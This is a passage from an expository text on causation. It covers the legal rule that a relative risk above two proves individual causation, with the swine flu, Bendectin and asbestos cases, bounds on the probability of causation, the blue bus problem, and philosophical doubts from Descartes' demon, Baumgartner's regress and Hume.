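| 0.40 (Mack's preferred figure) | 2.0 | 49% |
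| 0.44 (the highest estimate, from Minnesota) | 1.8 | 44% |

Schwarzer saw no good reason to choose one estimate over the others. He held that the plaintiffs had to show a late rate more than twice the highest estimate, and he ruled against them because they had not.

That requirement seems stricter than "more likely than not". The seven estimates that Schwarzer lists average about 0.29, which with a late rate of 0.79 would give a 63 percent probability of causation. His doubts about the 0.79 are a better reason for the verdict. That rate rested on a handful of cases, and Bear's corrected rates rose and fell from week to week, which nobody could explain biologically.

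In a similar case in 1986, a federal judge in Missouri reached the opposite result, finding for Louis Manko, who had also fallen ill about thirteen weeks after vaccination. Freedman and Stark (1999), in *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, used the episode to question the rule and concluded that there is a considerable gap between a relative risk and proof of what made one person ill.

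### When the formula fails

Part of that gap comes from confounding. The formula treats the whole difference between exposed and unexposed people as an effect of the exposure. Someone who only observes the dead switch on the porch finds a relative risk of 2.8. The formula then gives a 65 percent chance that the switch lit the lamp on any given occasion, but the true chance is zero. A court therefore has to settle general causation first, and a relative risk barely above two leaves little room for error.

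The formula also assumes that the patient is like the people in the study. Someone who had a viral infection the week before developing GBS had another possible cause, so the average for vaccinated people may be too high for that patient. Genes can matter in the same way. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a post on the defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman's blog, cites a 2025 Illinois trial over colorectal cancer in which the plaintiff had not taken a test for a relevant mutation and the jury found for the drug company.

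Finally, the formula assumes that the exposure never protects anyone. If it protects some people, the relative risk can understate the harm to others.

### Did the aspirin cure Ann's headache?

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the example of Ann, who takes aspirin for a headache and recovers. In a large randomised trial of people like Ann, 30 percent recovered with aspirin and 12 percent without it. Before she takes the tablet, these two figures are enough for her to decide whether to take it. Afterwards, the question is whether she would have recovered without it, which nobody can observe.

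Take 100 people like Ann, and let x be the number who recover with aspirin but would not recover without it. The trial fixes the totals, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Would recover without aspirin | Would not recover without aspirin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with aspirin | 30 − x | x | 30 |
| Would not recover with aspirin | x − 18 | 88 − x | 70 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

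The number of people in a group can't be negative, so x is at least 18 and at most 30. Ann took aspirin and recovered, so she is one of the 30 in the top row. The probability that aspirin cured her is x/30, which is between 18/30 and 30/30, or 60 to 100 percent.

If x is 18, aspirin cures 18 people, and another 12 recover with or without it. If x is 30, aspirin cures 30 people but keeps 12 others from recovering, and the trial would have the same result. Aspirin is unlikely to prolong so many headaches. If it never prolongs one, an assumption that statisticians call *monotonicity*, then x is 18 and the probability is exactly 60 percent.

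The relative "risk" of recovery here is 30/12, or 2.5, and 1 − 1/2.5 is 60 percent. The formula thus gives the lowest possible probability of causation, whether or not monotonicity holds. If the relative risk is above two, is free of confounding and applies to this patient, causation is more likely than not, even if the treatment harms some people and helps others.

A relative risk below two doesn't show that the probability of causation is below 50 percent. If 3 in 1,000 people who take a drug fall ill, and 2 in 1,000 who don't take it do, the relative risk is 1.5 and the probability of causation is between 33 and 100 percent. It would be 100 percent if the drug caused all 3 cases and prevented the 2 that would have occurred without it. As Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018) stress in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, we can conclude only that we can't be sure the probability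 is above 50 percent.

Very common outcomes are an exception. Suppose 90 percent of patients recover with a pill and 80 percent without it. Without the pill, 20 of every 100 would not recover, so it can have cured at most 20 of the 90 who recover with it, or 22 percent. But the diseases that people sue over are usually rare, so the upper limit is normally 100 percent.

The answer also depends on what we imagine in place of the aspirin. If Ann would otherwise have taken paracetamol, her headache might well have gone anyway. In court, the choice of alternative can be a matter of policy. When US authorities sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, the companies could argue that smokers die early and so save public money. As Dawid, Musio and Fienberg note, courts usually refused to hear this defence and compared the actual costs with those of an imaginary population that lives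 just as long but is healthier because it smokes less.

### Bendectin, and a ratio below two

The rule became much better known when Judge Kozinski (1995), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, applied it to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that about 17.5 million pregnant women had taken. Two children with malformed limbs had sued its maker. Fewer than one baby in 1,000 has such a defect, and Kozinski held that the plaintiffs had to show a rate of more than two in 1,000 among babies whose mothers took the drug. None of their experts claimed Bendectin more than doubled the risk. Most would testify only that it was "capable of causing" birth defects, and the plaintiffs lost.

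Kozinski added that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation". The aspirin example shows that this is wrong as a general claim about probability. The outcome doesn't depend on it, though, because the plaintiffs had the burden of proof. Their case was also weak, since every published study had concluded that Bendectin doesn't cause birth defects.

In a footnote, Kozinski described how a plaintiff might succeed with a relative risk below two, by showing that a higher figure applies to people like the plaintiff. Suppose both smoking and drinking in pregnancy cause a birth defect, and half of all mothers drink. With invented rates per 1,000 births:

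| | Mother doesn't smoke | Mother smokes | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother doesn't drink | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Mother drinks | 5 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 23% |
| All mothers | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 33% |

Smoking adds 1.5 cases per 1,000 in both groups, but it accounts for a larger share of cases in the group with fewer other causes. The child of a smoker who never drank could win on these figures, but a court that used the average would reject the claim.

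American courts have used the rule many times since. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists several lawsuits over silicone breast implants, including one in which the court dismissed a relative risk of 1.24 as too close to 1 to take seriously. General causation needs no such threshold, since a weak cause is still a cause. Tortini criticises a federal appeal court for accepting an expert's statement that there is no general rule about how large an association has to be, but the statement seems correct for general causation.

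### What American judges read about relative risk

Many of these courts relied on the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US federal judges. Tortini quotes its 1994 edition, which gave a relative risk above 2.0 as the threshold for concluding that an agent more likely than not caused a person's disease. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) notes that the manual's epidemiology chapter later added a warning that calculating the probability of causation from the relative risk may be unreliable if an exposure makes a disease start earlier.

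The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* appeared on the last day of 2025. According to Tortini, its epidemiology chapter keeps much of the earlier text but corrects an error about the margin of uncertainty around an estimate of risk. Steve Gold and the other contributors now warn that a 95 percent confidence interval does not have a 95 percent probability of containing the true value. A judge who sees a relative risk of 3 with an interval from 2.1 to 4.3 therefore can't conclude that the true figure is 95 percent certain to be above two. But the chapter's glossary still defines the interval as a range into which the true relative risk would fall in 95 percent of similar studies.

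The chapter also discusses *signature diseases*, which occur only after a particular exposure. For such a disease p₀ is zero, so the formula puts the probability of causation at 100 percent. One example is asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that by definition only asbestos can cause. Tortini replies that the diagnosis can still be wrong, because other kinds of scarring often look the same. The other example is a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took the synthetic oestrogen DES while pregnant. Tortini rejects this example because doctors knew of the cancer before pregnant women took DES.

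### Causes that hasten a disease

Sander Greenland argued in 1999 that courts were making a methodological error when they equated the formula with the probability of causation. His main example was an exposure that makes people ill sooner.

Suppose unexposed people develop a disease at a steady rate of 2 per 100 healthy people a year, and exposed people at a rate of 2.4. The ratio is 1.2, so the formula gives 17 percent. The exposure might make a few extra people ill each year without affecting anyone else. Or it might bring everyone's illness forward, so that a person who would have fallen ill after 30 years falls ill after 25. In that case it would have contributed to every exposed person's illness, even though the rates are the same as in the first case.

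Tortini replies that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after the first exposure. This works well when the effect is concentrated in a short period, as it was in the weeks after swine flu vaccination. It doesn't help with the steady rates above, because the ratio is 1.2 in every period. Tortini also argues that the plaintiff must produce evidence of any such pattern. That is a fair point about who should win the case, but it doesn't make 17 percent the right estimate.

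Part of the disagreement is about which question to ask. In the example where everyone falls ill sooner, only about 16 percent of the exposed patients would still have been healthy at the end of a five-year follow-up without the exposure, but all of them would have been healthy on the day they actually fell ill. Greenland's question seems better for a court, provided that the court bases damages on how much healthy life the plaintiff lost.

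### Combining a trial with everyday records

The range for Ann assumed that she was like the people in the trial. Someone who sees her reach for the aspirin may suspect that her headache is unusually bad, and then the trial's figures may not apply to her. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 how to handle this by combining a trial with records of people who chose for themselves. With E for taking aspirin and R for recovering, their lower limit for the probability of causation is

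[P(R) − P(R | do(no aspirin))] / P(E and R)

The first and last probabilities come from the records, and the one with the do-operator comes from the trial. (If the result is negative, the limit is zero.)

Suppose that of 100 people like Ann, 50 choose aspirin and 20 of these recover, while 8 of the 50 who don't take it recover. The trial shows that 12 of the 100 would recover if nobody took aspirin. Eight of those 12 are the people who recovered without it, so only 4 are aspirin takers. Therefore at least 16 of the 20 takers who recovered did so because of the aspirin. The formula gives the same answer, (0.28 − 0.12)/0.20, or 80 percent, compared with 60 percent from the trial alone.

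In a more striking example from Dawid and colleagues, 12 of every 100 people skip the aspirin and recover. They are the only people who would recover without it, so the aspirin caused the recovery of everyone who took it and recovered, and the probability of causation is 100 percent. Confounding, usually an obstacle, makes this conclusion possible. If people's choices were unrelated to how their headaches would turn out, the records would add no information to the trial results.

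Tian and Pearl's limits are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data. But they cover only exposures and outcomes with two values, such as aspirin or no aspirin. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved sharp limits for any number of values, such as several doses and degrees of illness. Suppose that 90 percent of people would stay well with no exposure, 20 percent would become mildly ill at a low dose, and 5 percent would become severely ill at a high dose. Then at most 5 percent of people would respond in all three ways, and data on people's own choices may lower that limit further.

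The proof establishes how much trials and records of this kind can show about such questions. If the sharp range runs from 40 to 90 percent, further analysis of the same figures cannot show whether causation is more likely than not. The court would need a new kind of data or a further assumption, such as monotonicity.

### Why civil courts settle for 51 percent

Suppose a court hears 100 claims, each with a 60 percent probability of causation. If it finds for every plaintiff, it will be wrong about 40 times. If it requires a probability of 80 percent, it will reject every claim and be wrong about 60 times. If each claim instead had a 40 percent probability, rejecting them all would produce fewer errors. A court therefore makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 50 percent, provided that its probabilities are accurate. This threshold follows from the loss rule in the discussion of paresis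 when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

In a dispute over money, it is reasonable to treat the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Wrongly denying someone $100,000 does about as much harm as wrongly making someone else pay it, though perhaps not when one party is an injured worker and the other is an insurance company. In criminal cases, a wrongful conviction is plainly worse than a wrongful acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91 percent. American courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for matters such as permanently ending a parent's rights over a child.

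The 50 percent threshold minimises the number of errors, but those errors can all favour the same party. Suppose a chemical has a relative risk of 1.67, so that it caused 40 percent of the cancers among 1,000 exposed patients. All 1,000 lose their cases, and the maker pays nothing for the 400 cancers it caused. If the relative risk is 2.5, all 1,000 win, and the maker pays for 400 cancers it didn't cause. Kozinski acknowledged both injustices in *Daubert* and thought some unfairness was inevitable as long as courts have to rely on probabilities.

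### The blue bus

Suppose a bus forces a driver off the road at night and disappears. The driver saw only that it was a bus, but can prove that the Blue Bus Company owns 80 percent of the buses in town. If a 51 percent probability is enough to prove a claim, the driver should win, yet many people, including many lawyers, would refuse to find the company liable. The law professor Laurence Tribe made the example famous in 1971. It resembles a 1945 case in which the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a driver's claim against the only company licensed to run a bus line on the street in question.

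The reluctance persists even when people understand the probability. In experiments that the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, people put the probability at about 80 percent whether the evidence was the company's share of the traffic or a witness who was right 80 percent of the time, but they were much more willing to hold the company liable when the evidence was the witness.

When the relative risk is five, the probability that the vaccine caused a vaccinated patient's illness is the same 80 percent, and the patient's case also relies on statistics alone. Anyone who would let the patient win and the driver lose needs to explain why.

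David Kaye, an expert on legal evidence, suggested that the probability isn't really 80 percent. A driver with a good case would normally look for timetables, paint marks or witnesses, so if the driver offers only the company's share of the buses, we may suspect that the other evidence was unhelpful. This is often true in practice, but many people still hesitate even if we suppose that the driver searched thoroughly and found nothing.

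The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the evidence has to be causally connected with the accident. A witness says the bus was blue because it *was* blue, but the company would own 80 percent of the buses whichever bus caused the accident. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made the related argument in 2012 that good evidence is *sensitive*. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but the ownership figures would have been the same.

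Both accounts describe a real difference between the witness and the ownership figures. It is less clear why a court should care about that difference if the witness is wrong just as often. Both accounts also seem to count against the vaccinated patient, since the relative risk would be five whether or not the vaccine caused this case.

Martin Smith, another philosopher, points out that if the witness turns out to be wrong, something must explain the error, such as bad light or a lie. If the bus turns out to be red, there is nothing to explain, because one bus in five is red. But we want courts to avoid mistakes, and a mistake with an explanation harms the loser just as much. The legal scholar Charles Nesson argued that the public has to be able to accept a verdict as a statement about what happened, not merely as a bet. That may explain why people resist verdicts based on statistics alone,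 but a court that refuses to give them for this reason will make more mistakes. If Blue's buses cause 80 of 100 such accidents, finding against Blue every time produces 20 wrong verdicts, while never doing so produces 80.

Scholars of law and economics, such as Richard Posner, look at incentives. If injured drivers could win with ownership figures alone, Blue would pay for every unidentified accident and its smaller rival for none, so the rival would have less reason to drive carefully. Injured drivers would also have little reason to look for better evidence. This seems the best defence of the refusal, and it holds even if Blue's bus probably caused the accident. It also helps explain why the vaccine case is different. If the vaccine didn't cause the patient's GBS, the patient would have developed it anyway, so no careless rival escapes payment, and there is usually no better evidence for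 the patient to find.

### Other ways to decide who pays

Some courts and governments have chosen rules that accept less than a doubled risk, or demand more. They would treat a weak cause and a strong one as follows:

| Rule | Relative risk of 1.18 (probability of causation 15%) | Relative risk of 10 (probability of causation 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling of risk | No payment | Full payment |
| UK rule for mesothelioma | Full payment | Full payment |
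| South Korean rule for diseases with several causes | Not enough alone | Not enough alone |
| Proportional compensation | 15% of the loss | 90% of the loss |
| US scheme for nuclear weapons workers | Depends on the uncertainty | Full payment, in practice |

The figure of 1.18 comes from *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011. Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Her factory job had exposed her to a little asbestos, and she had also breathed the small amount in the air everywhere. The trial judge found that the job had raised her risk from about 24 to 28 in a million, or by 18 percent. The doubling rule would have defeated the claim, but the Supreme Court held that in mesothelioma cases the claimant need only show that the employer materially increased the risk.

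British judges had created this exception in 2002 for workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Scientists couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so a worker with three equally careless employers could never show that any one of them was more likely than not responsible. The exception makes sense for such a worker, because one of the three employers probably caused the cancer. In Costello's case the main alternative cause was asbestos in the ordinary air, so her employer probably paid for a cancer it hadn't caused.

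South Korea's Supreme Court, by contrast, has held that when a disease has several possible causes, a statistical link is not enough to prove causation in an individual. The plaintiff must also present individual evidence, such as the amount and timing of the exposure, earlier health, habits and family history. In 2013 the court ruled on claims by Vietnam War veterans against the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin. It upheld compensation for 39 veterans with chloracne, a skin disease it regarded as specific to dioxin, but rejected claims for diseases such as diabetes and various cancers. In 2014 it applied the same approach to smokers with lung cancer, who also lost.

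Such evidence can change the probability substantially, as with the mother who smokes but doesn't drink, so it is reasonable to ask for it. It is harder to justify treating even a very high relative risk as insufficient. If smokers have ten times the risk of lung cancer, at least 90 percent of the smokers who get it would not have got it without smoking. A court that rejects all their claims for lack of further evidence will be wrong about most of them.

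Proportional compensation pays each possible victim a share of their loss equal to the probability of causation. Suppose the chemical caused 400 of the 1,000 patients' cancers, and each patient lost $100,000. Each would receive $40,000, and the maker would pay $40 million, exactly the harm it did, which gives companies the right incentive. But the 400 real victims would each receive $60,000 too little, and the other 600 would each receive $40,000 they weren't owed. These errors total $48 million, compared with $40 million if nobody received anything.

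A British scheme for workers in the nuclear industry compromises between the two. It pays in full if the probability that radiation caused the cancer is at least 50 percent, and pays a quarter, a half or three quarters of the full amount for probabilities between 20 and 50 percent. California's Supreme Court used a version of proportional payment in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken DES. Many companies had made identical pills, and the daughters couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court based each company's share of the damages on its share of the market. The same solution would work for the blue bus, with Blue paying 80 percent of the cost of each unidentified accident.

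The US scheme for nuclear weapons workers, which Congress created in 2000, keeps the 50 percent threshold but applies it to an unusually generous estimate. Officials calculate a range for the probability that radiation at work caused the cancer, allowing for uncertainty about the dose and its effects. They pay if the upper 99 percent limit of that range is at least 50 percent. For example, a worker's relative risk might have a best estimate of 1.3 and an upper limit of 2.2, which correspond to probabilities of 23 and 55 percent. The worker would receive full compensation, although radiation probably didn't cause the cancer.

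This is nearly the reverse of what Schwarzer did in *Cook*, where the plaintiffs had to double the *highest* plausible background rate, so that the uncertainty counted against them. One defense of the scheme is that the government exposed these workers and kept the records of their doses, so any gaps should count against the government. But oddly, of two workers with the same best estimate of 23 percent, the one whose dose is less certain is more likely to be paid.

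## Descartes' demon: a confounder that no experiment can exclude

The doubts in the medical and legal cases had remedies, at least in principle, such as recruiting more people, studying twins or letting a computer assign the tablets. In 1641 René Descartes described a doubt that none of these would remove. He opens the *Meditations on First Philosophy* by recalling how many false opinions he had accepted since his youth, and resolves to discard all his opinions and start again from the foundations. He then looks for reasons, however far-fetched, to doubt each kind of belief. His senses have sometimes misled him, and he has dreamt that he was sitting by the fire when he was in bed. Finally, he supposes that a powerful and malicious demon devotes all its skill to deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth and even his own hands may be illusions.

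Descartes didn't believe in the demon but used it to guard against his old habits of thought, since someone who believes nothing can't be tricked into believing something false. His argument isn't specifically about causes, so to apply it to causal claims we have to say what the demon does.

### Three demons

Suppose you keep flipping a switch, and the lamp is always on when the switch is up and off when it is down. Any of three demons could be involved.

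The *watcher* looks at a switch that has no wires and lights the lamp whenever you flip the switch up. You are wrong about how the switch works, but on Woodward's definition the switch still causes the light, because an intervention on the switch would change the lamp. The watcher is part of the mechanism, like an electrical relay.

The *puppeteer* decides when the lamp will be on, lights it at those times, and makes you flip the switch to match. If anything outside the puppeteer's control moved the switch, the lamp would not respond, so the switch doesn't cause the light. The puppeteer is a confounder because it affects both the switch and the light.

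The *forger* leaves the switch and the lamp alone but gives you false memories of what happened. The switch may or may not be wired to the lamp.

| Demon | What would happen if something else moved the switch? | Does the switch cause the light? | Is the demon a confounder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | The lamp would follow the switch | Yes | No |
| Puppeteer | The lamp would follow the demon's plan | No | Yes |
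| Forger | It depends on the wiring | It depends on the wiring | No |

Harmless versions of all three can occur on a film set. An actor flips a dummy switch, and a technician who sees this lights the lamp. Alternatively, the actor and the technician both follow a recorded countdown, so the lamp comes on even if the actor misses the cue. Or nobody lights a lamp, and an editor adds the glow afterwards.

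Descartes' own demon is closest to the forger, since it makes him believe in things that may not exist. But the forger threatens every kind of evidence. If your memories may be false, you can't be sure that you have a sister or had breakfast this morning, and neither belief is about causation. Only the puppeteer raises a problem specific to causal claims.

You can't rule out the puppeteer by letting a coin toss, a table of random numbers, or a friend decide when you flip the switch, because the puppeteer can control those too. Condition M3 on interventions fails every time, because whatever sets the switch has a cause that also lights the lamp.

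Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, describe a human puppeteer. Whenever your brain is in a certain state, you raise your hand five seconds later. A neuroscientist monitors your brain and sounds a beep six seconds after that state occurs, so you conclude that raising your hand causes the beep. You could discover the trick by asking someone to lift your hand for you while your brain is in some other state, because there would be no beep. The neuroscientist exploits only one of the ways in which your hand can move, whereas Descartes' demon could control all of them. (Physicists have discussed a hypothesis with a similar structure, in which a hidden cause affects both the experimenters' choices and their results.)

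### Occasionalism and simulated worlds

Some philosophers and theologians have believed in something like the watcher. According to occasionalism, God produces every effect directly. Al-Ghazali argued in the eleventh century that when fire touches cotton, God burns the cotton, and we observe only that the burning happens when the fire is there. In the seventeenth century, Nicolas Malebranche held that created things are only the occasions on which God acts.

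On Woodward's definition, the fire would still cause the burning as long as God's action depends on where the fire is. Malebranche's God acts by general rules, so moving the fire away would save the cotton. Malebranche would reply that the fire has no power of its own and so isn't a *true* cause. They disagree about what produces the burning, and no experiment with fire and cotton could help settle that. If God instead decided every event separately, including each movement of the fire, it would be unclear whether the cotton's burning depended on the fire at all.

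David Chalmers similarly argues that people who had always lived in a computer simulation would still have mostly true beliefs. Their lamps would be made of computation at the deepest level, but they would be real lamps, much as ours are real although they are mostly empty space. If the program calculates a lamp's state from the position of its switch, the switch causes the light in that world. If the computer only plays back a recording, it doesn't, just as a character in a film can't cause anything by flipping a switch. So a causal claim can still be true even if the world is made of something very strange, provided that the right things still depend on each other.

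### Why more trials do not help

Suppose you toss a coin to set the switch on each of twenty trials, and the lamp matches the switch every time. If the two had no connection, each match would have a probability of one half, so twenty in a row would have a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Coincidence is no longer a serious possibility. But you would see exactly the same results whether the switch worked or a puppeteer always made the lamp match it.

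To see what this does to your confidence, suppose you began with these invented probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Probability before the trials | Probability of twenty matches if it is true | Probability after the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch works the lamp | 50% | 1 | 99.8% |
| There is no connection | 49.9% | About 1 in a million | About 0.0001% |
| A puppeteer makes them match | 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% |

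The odds of a working switch against a puppeteer were 500 to 1 before the trials and are the same afterwards. The results are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1, and would be even after a million trials. Your confidence in the switch can therefore never exceed 500/501. The trials also double the probability of the puppeteer, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, because they rule out the main alternative to both hypotheses.

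An experiment can exclude an ordinary confounder but not the puppeteer. If darkness explains why the dead switch on the porch correlates with the lamp, the correlation will disappear once a coin decides the switch's position. The bounds on how strong a confounder must be made Fisher's genotype so implausible, but they don't exclude the puppeteer either, because its links with the switch and the lamp are as strong as possible.

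The puppeteer has this protection only because we assumed it wants the lamp to match the switch. A demon equally likely to choose any sequence of "on" and "off" would have about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the matching one, so the trials would count against it as heavily as they do against coincidence.

### A regress without a demon

A similar problem arises without a demon. In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, Baumgartner asks how anyone could know that the coin toss is an intervention on the switch if "cause" is defined as Woodward defines it.

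An intervention on the switch has to cause the switch's position. To show that the coin does this, we need to intervene on the coin and see whether the switch changes. But to know that this second act is an intervention, we have to know that it causes how the coin lands, which requires a third intervention, and so on without end. We also have to check that the coin doesn't affect the lamp by a route that bypasses the switch, so we hold the switch fixed with another intervention and see whether the lamp still varies with the coin. This starts a separate regress, because that intervention needs checking too.

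Baumgartner's regress concerns knowledge, whereas Strandin's, described earlier, concerns what "cause" means. Baumgartner grants that the definition may be informative but argues that nobody can use it to identify even one cause in a finite number of steps.

Scientists are familiar with the beginning of this regress. In *Identifying intervention variables*, Baumgartner and Drouet imagine researchers who want to know whether depression causes insomnia. The researchers give patients an antidepressant and see whether the patients sleep better. The result is informative only if the drug doesn't affect sleep directly, so the researchers must first study its side effects. Baumgartner and Drouet also mention the nineteenth-century dispute between Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet over whether life can arise spontaneously. To remove any germs from the air, Pasteur's side heated it, filtered it through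 cotton or passed it through sulphuric acid. The two sides disagreed about whether this only removed germs or also destroyed something in the air that spontaneous generation needed.

Scientists stop when they reach something they already know, and Woodward gives the same answer. He says everybody knows that a coin toss is an intervention on who gets a drug in a randomised trial. Baumgartner agrees that we know this but asks how. Applying Woodward's definition to the coin would start the regress again. Nor could anybody ever confirm a rule of thumb for identifying interventions. People can judge whether a ring is gold by its price, but they trust the price only because chemists can test some rings and confirm that the expensive ones tend to be gold. For interventions, the test would be Woodward's definition, and applying it never gives a result.

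Baumgartner concludes that when we recognise the coin toss as an intervention, we must be using some other idea of causation. A simple probabilistic theory would be enough, for example, because the toss comes before the treatment and correlates with it, and no third factor explains the correlation.

One could also *assume* that the coin is an intervention. Baumgartner shows how much our causal conclusions would then depend on that assumption. To make the example concrete, suppose a boiler's pressure correlates with the position of a valve, the pitch of a whistle and the speed of a turbine, and that once we know the pressure, none of the other three helps us predict another. The usual rules for inferring causes from correlations allow four arrangements. The pressure could drive all three, or any one of the three could drive the pressure, which then drives the other two. If we assume that the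 valve is an intervention on the pressure, it follows that the pressure drives the whistle. If we assume instead that the whistle is the intervention, it follows that the pressure drives the valve. Both arguments are valid, but at most one has a true premise, and we can't tell which from the data.

Baumgartner and Drouet found a further difficulty when they examined the standard methods for inferring causes from observational statistics. These methods can sometimes identify an intervention. But under their usual assumptions, including faithfulness, whenever they establish that I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, they also establish whether X causes Y, so there is no need to carry out the intervention. Under weaker assumptions, which are easier to defend, the experiment can still be needed to find out whether X causes Y.

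### How people might have started

Gijsbers and de Bruin think that the regress leaves Woodward's definition intact but makes it a mystery how anyone acquired causal knowledge. They compare the regress to defining a law as a rule that the legislature has made, and the legislature as the body that the laws authorise to make rules. Both definitions could be correct, but nobody could use them to find the first law.

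Their solution is that people begin with a simpler idea, much like von Wright's, in which a cause is something you can do to bring about a result. Suppose that apples fall when you kick a tree, and that the sun sets when you yawn. You can test both connections by acting on a whim. The apples still fall if you kick the tree at odd hours, but the sun also sets if you stop yourself from yawning. You don't need to know already what an intervention is to run these tests. Once people have learned some causes this way, they want to reason about causes that aren't actions, such as wind blowing the apples down. Woodward's conditions describe which natural changes are as informative as actions taken on a whim.

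Research on infants gives this story some support. At about nine months, babies seem to connect their actions with their effects. In one experiment, ten-month-olds who had practised pulling a cane to get a toy understood another person's use of the cane more readily than those who had only watched.

The method works because our whims seldom share a cause with their apparent results. Gijsbers and de Bruin acknowledge that this is a contingent fact about our world. They have therefore explained how creatures in a world where this holds could get justified causal beliefs without already having any. That answers Baumgartner's question about how inquiry could begin, but it doesn't help against the puppeteer, who causes our whims as well as their apparent results.

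The philosopher of science John Norton ends the regress more abruptly. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Norton, 2021) treats at least some interventions as a basic human idea that needs no causal definition. Flipping a switch is an intervention, and causation begins with what follows from it in the circuit. On this view, nothing counts as a cause unless people can manipulate it. Norton accepts this and sees no reason to say that electric currents deep inside the earth cause its magnetic field, because physics already describes how they are connected and the word "cause" would add no new fact. Anyone who thinks that the moon causes the tides will find this restriction hard to accept. Norton's approach also doesn't exclude the puppeteer. We can call the flip an intervention without asking where it came from, but we still have to find out whether the light resulted from it or only accompanied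 it.

Baumgartner's preferred remedy, to define causation without mentioning interventions, also has a drawback, because it could change the theory's answers as well as its wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, the circularity seems essential to what distinguishes interventionism from an account like Lewis's. The two accounts disagree about the radio dial, for example.

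The regress shows that wherever an investigation stops, it relies on some causal belief that it hasn't tested, even if nobody has any reason to suspect a demon. The puppeteer is one way that belief could be false.

### Hume's doubt

David Hume raised a different doubt in the eighteenth century. We infer that bread will nourish us tomorrow because it has always nourished us before. If someone supposes that such a regularity will fail, Hume asks, "what logic, what process of argument secures you against this supposition?" Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* sets out Hume's reasons for thinking that nothing justifies the inference. Pure logic can't justify it, because we can imagine without contradiction that bread stops being nourishing. Experience can't either, because an argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what we wanted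 to show.

Hume also held that we never observe a cause making its effect happen. We see one billiard ball hit another and the second one move, but we see no further link between the two events. Norton complains that Hume mixed this doubt about causes with a doubt about induction, which is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

The demon helps to separate them. Suppose God guaranteed that the lamp would match the switch for ever. Hume's doubt about the future would disappear, but you still wouldn't know whether the switch works or a puppeteer controls both. Suppose instead you knew that the switch had lit the lamp a thousand times. That would rule out the puppeteer for those thousand flips, but Hume could still ask why it should happen again tomorrow.

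Hume's problem can also be stated as a regress that looks much like Baumgartner's. Skeels describes it in *A Tale of Two Nortons*. An inductive inference relies on a rule, and the rule needs a justification, such as the principle that nature is uniform. That principle isn't a truth of logic, so we need an inductive rule to support it. Using the same rule would be circular, and a new rule would need its own justification.

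Rothman and Greenland write that "causal propositions cannot be proved", a point they trace to Hume. They are answering critics who think that causation can be proved in the laboratory but not in epidemiology. They argue that experiments don't come close to proof either. For example, someone who believes that swamp gas causes malaria could drain some swamps and not others. Malaria would become rarer where the swamps were drained, as the theory predicts, but only because mosquitoes had lost their breeding grounds.

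### True, known and certain

Saying that a causal claim cannot be proved is different from saying that nobody knows it or that it is false. A causal claim is *true* if it describes the world correctly, whether or not anyone has checked. Someone *knows* it if it is true and they believe it on good enough grounds, not by luck. It is *certain*, in the strict sense that concerned Descartes, if those grounds leave no possibility of error.

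Rothman and Greenland mention a writer called Cheever, who in 1861 gave the idea that vermin spread typhus as an example of something ridiculous. Lice do spread typhus, so the claim was true in 1861, although nobody knew it. We know it now, but it still isn't certain in Descartes' sense.

The demon takes away certainty at once, but it takes more argument to show that it takes away knowledge:

1. If you know that the switch causes the light, you know that no puppeteer is behind both.
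2. You don't know that no puppeteer is behind both.
3. So you don't know that the switch causes the light.

Even if this argument succeeds, the switch may still cause the light. The conclusion is about you, not about the wiring.

**Fallibilism** is the view that we can know things without being certain of them. A fallibilist can reject the second step and say that you do know there is no puppeteer, even though you could conceivably be wrong. This fits how we use the word "know", since we say a doctor knows that syphilis causes paresis and would think it odd to deny this because of a demon. But fallibilists have to say what turns a probable belief into knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million doesn't *know* that it will lose, although losing is far more probable than the 99.8 percent in the table. And if we can't distinguish a working switch from a puppeteer by running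 trials, our knowledge that there is no puppeteer must come from something other than the trials.

G. E. Moore argued that he knew he had two hands, and was more certain of this than of any philosophical argument against it. A follower of Moore could say the same about the switch and conclude that there is no puppeteer. This reply gives us good reason to suspect a mistake in the sceptic's argument, but doesn't show where the mistake is. It is much less convincing for causal claims that are harder to establish. Many doctors in the 1990s were confident that hormone therapy protected the heart, but their confidence wasn't a good reason to dismiss the critics.

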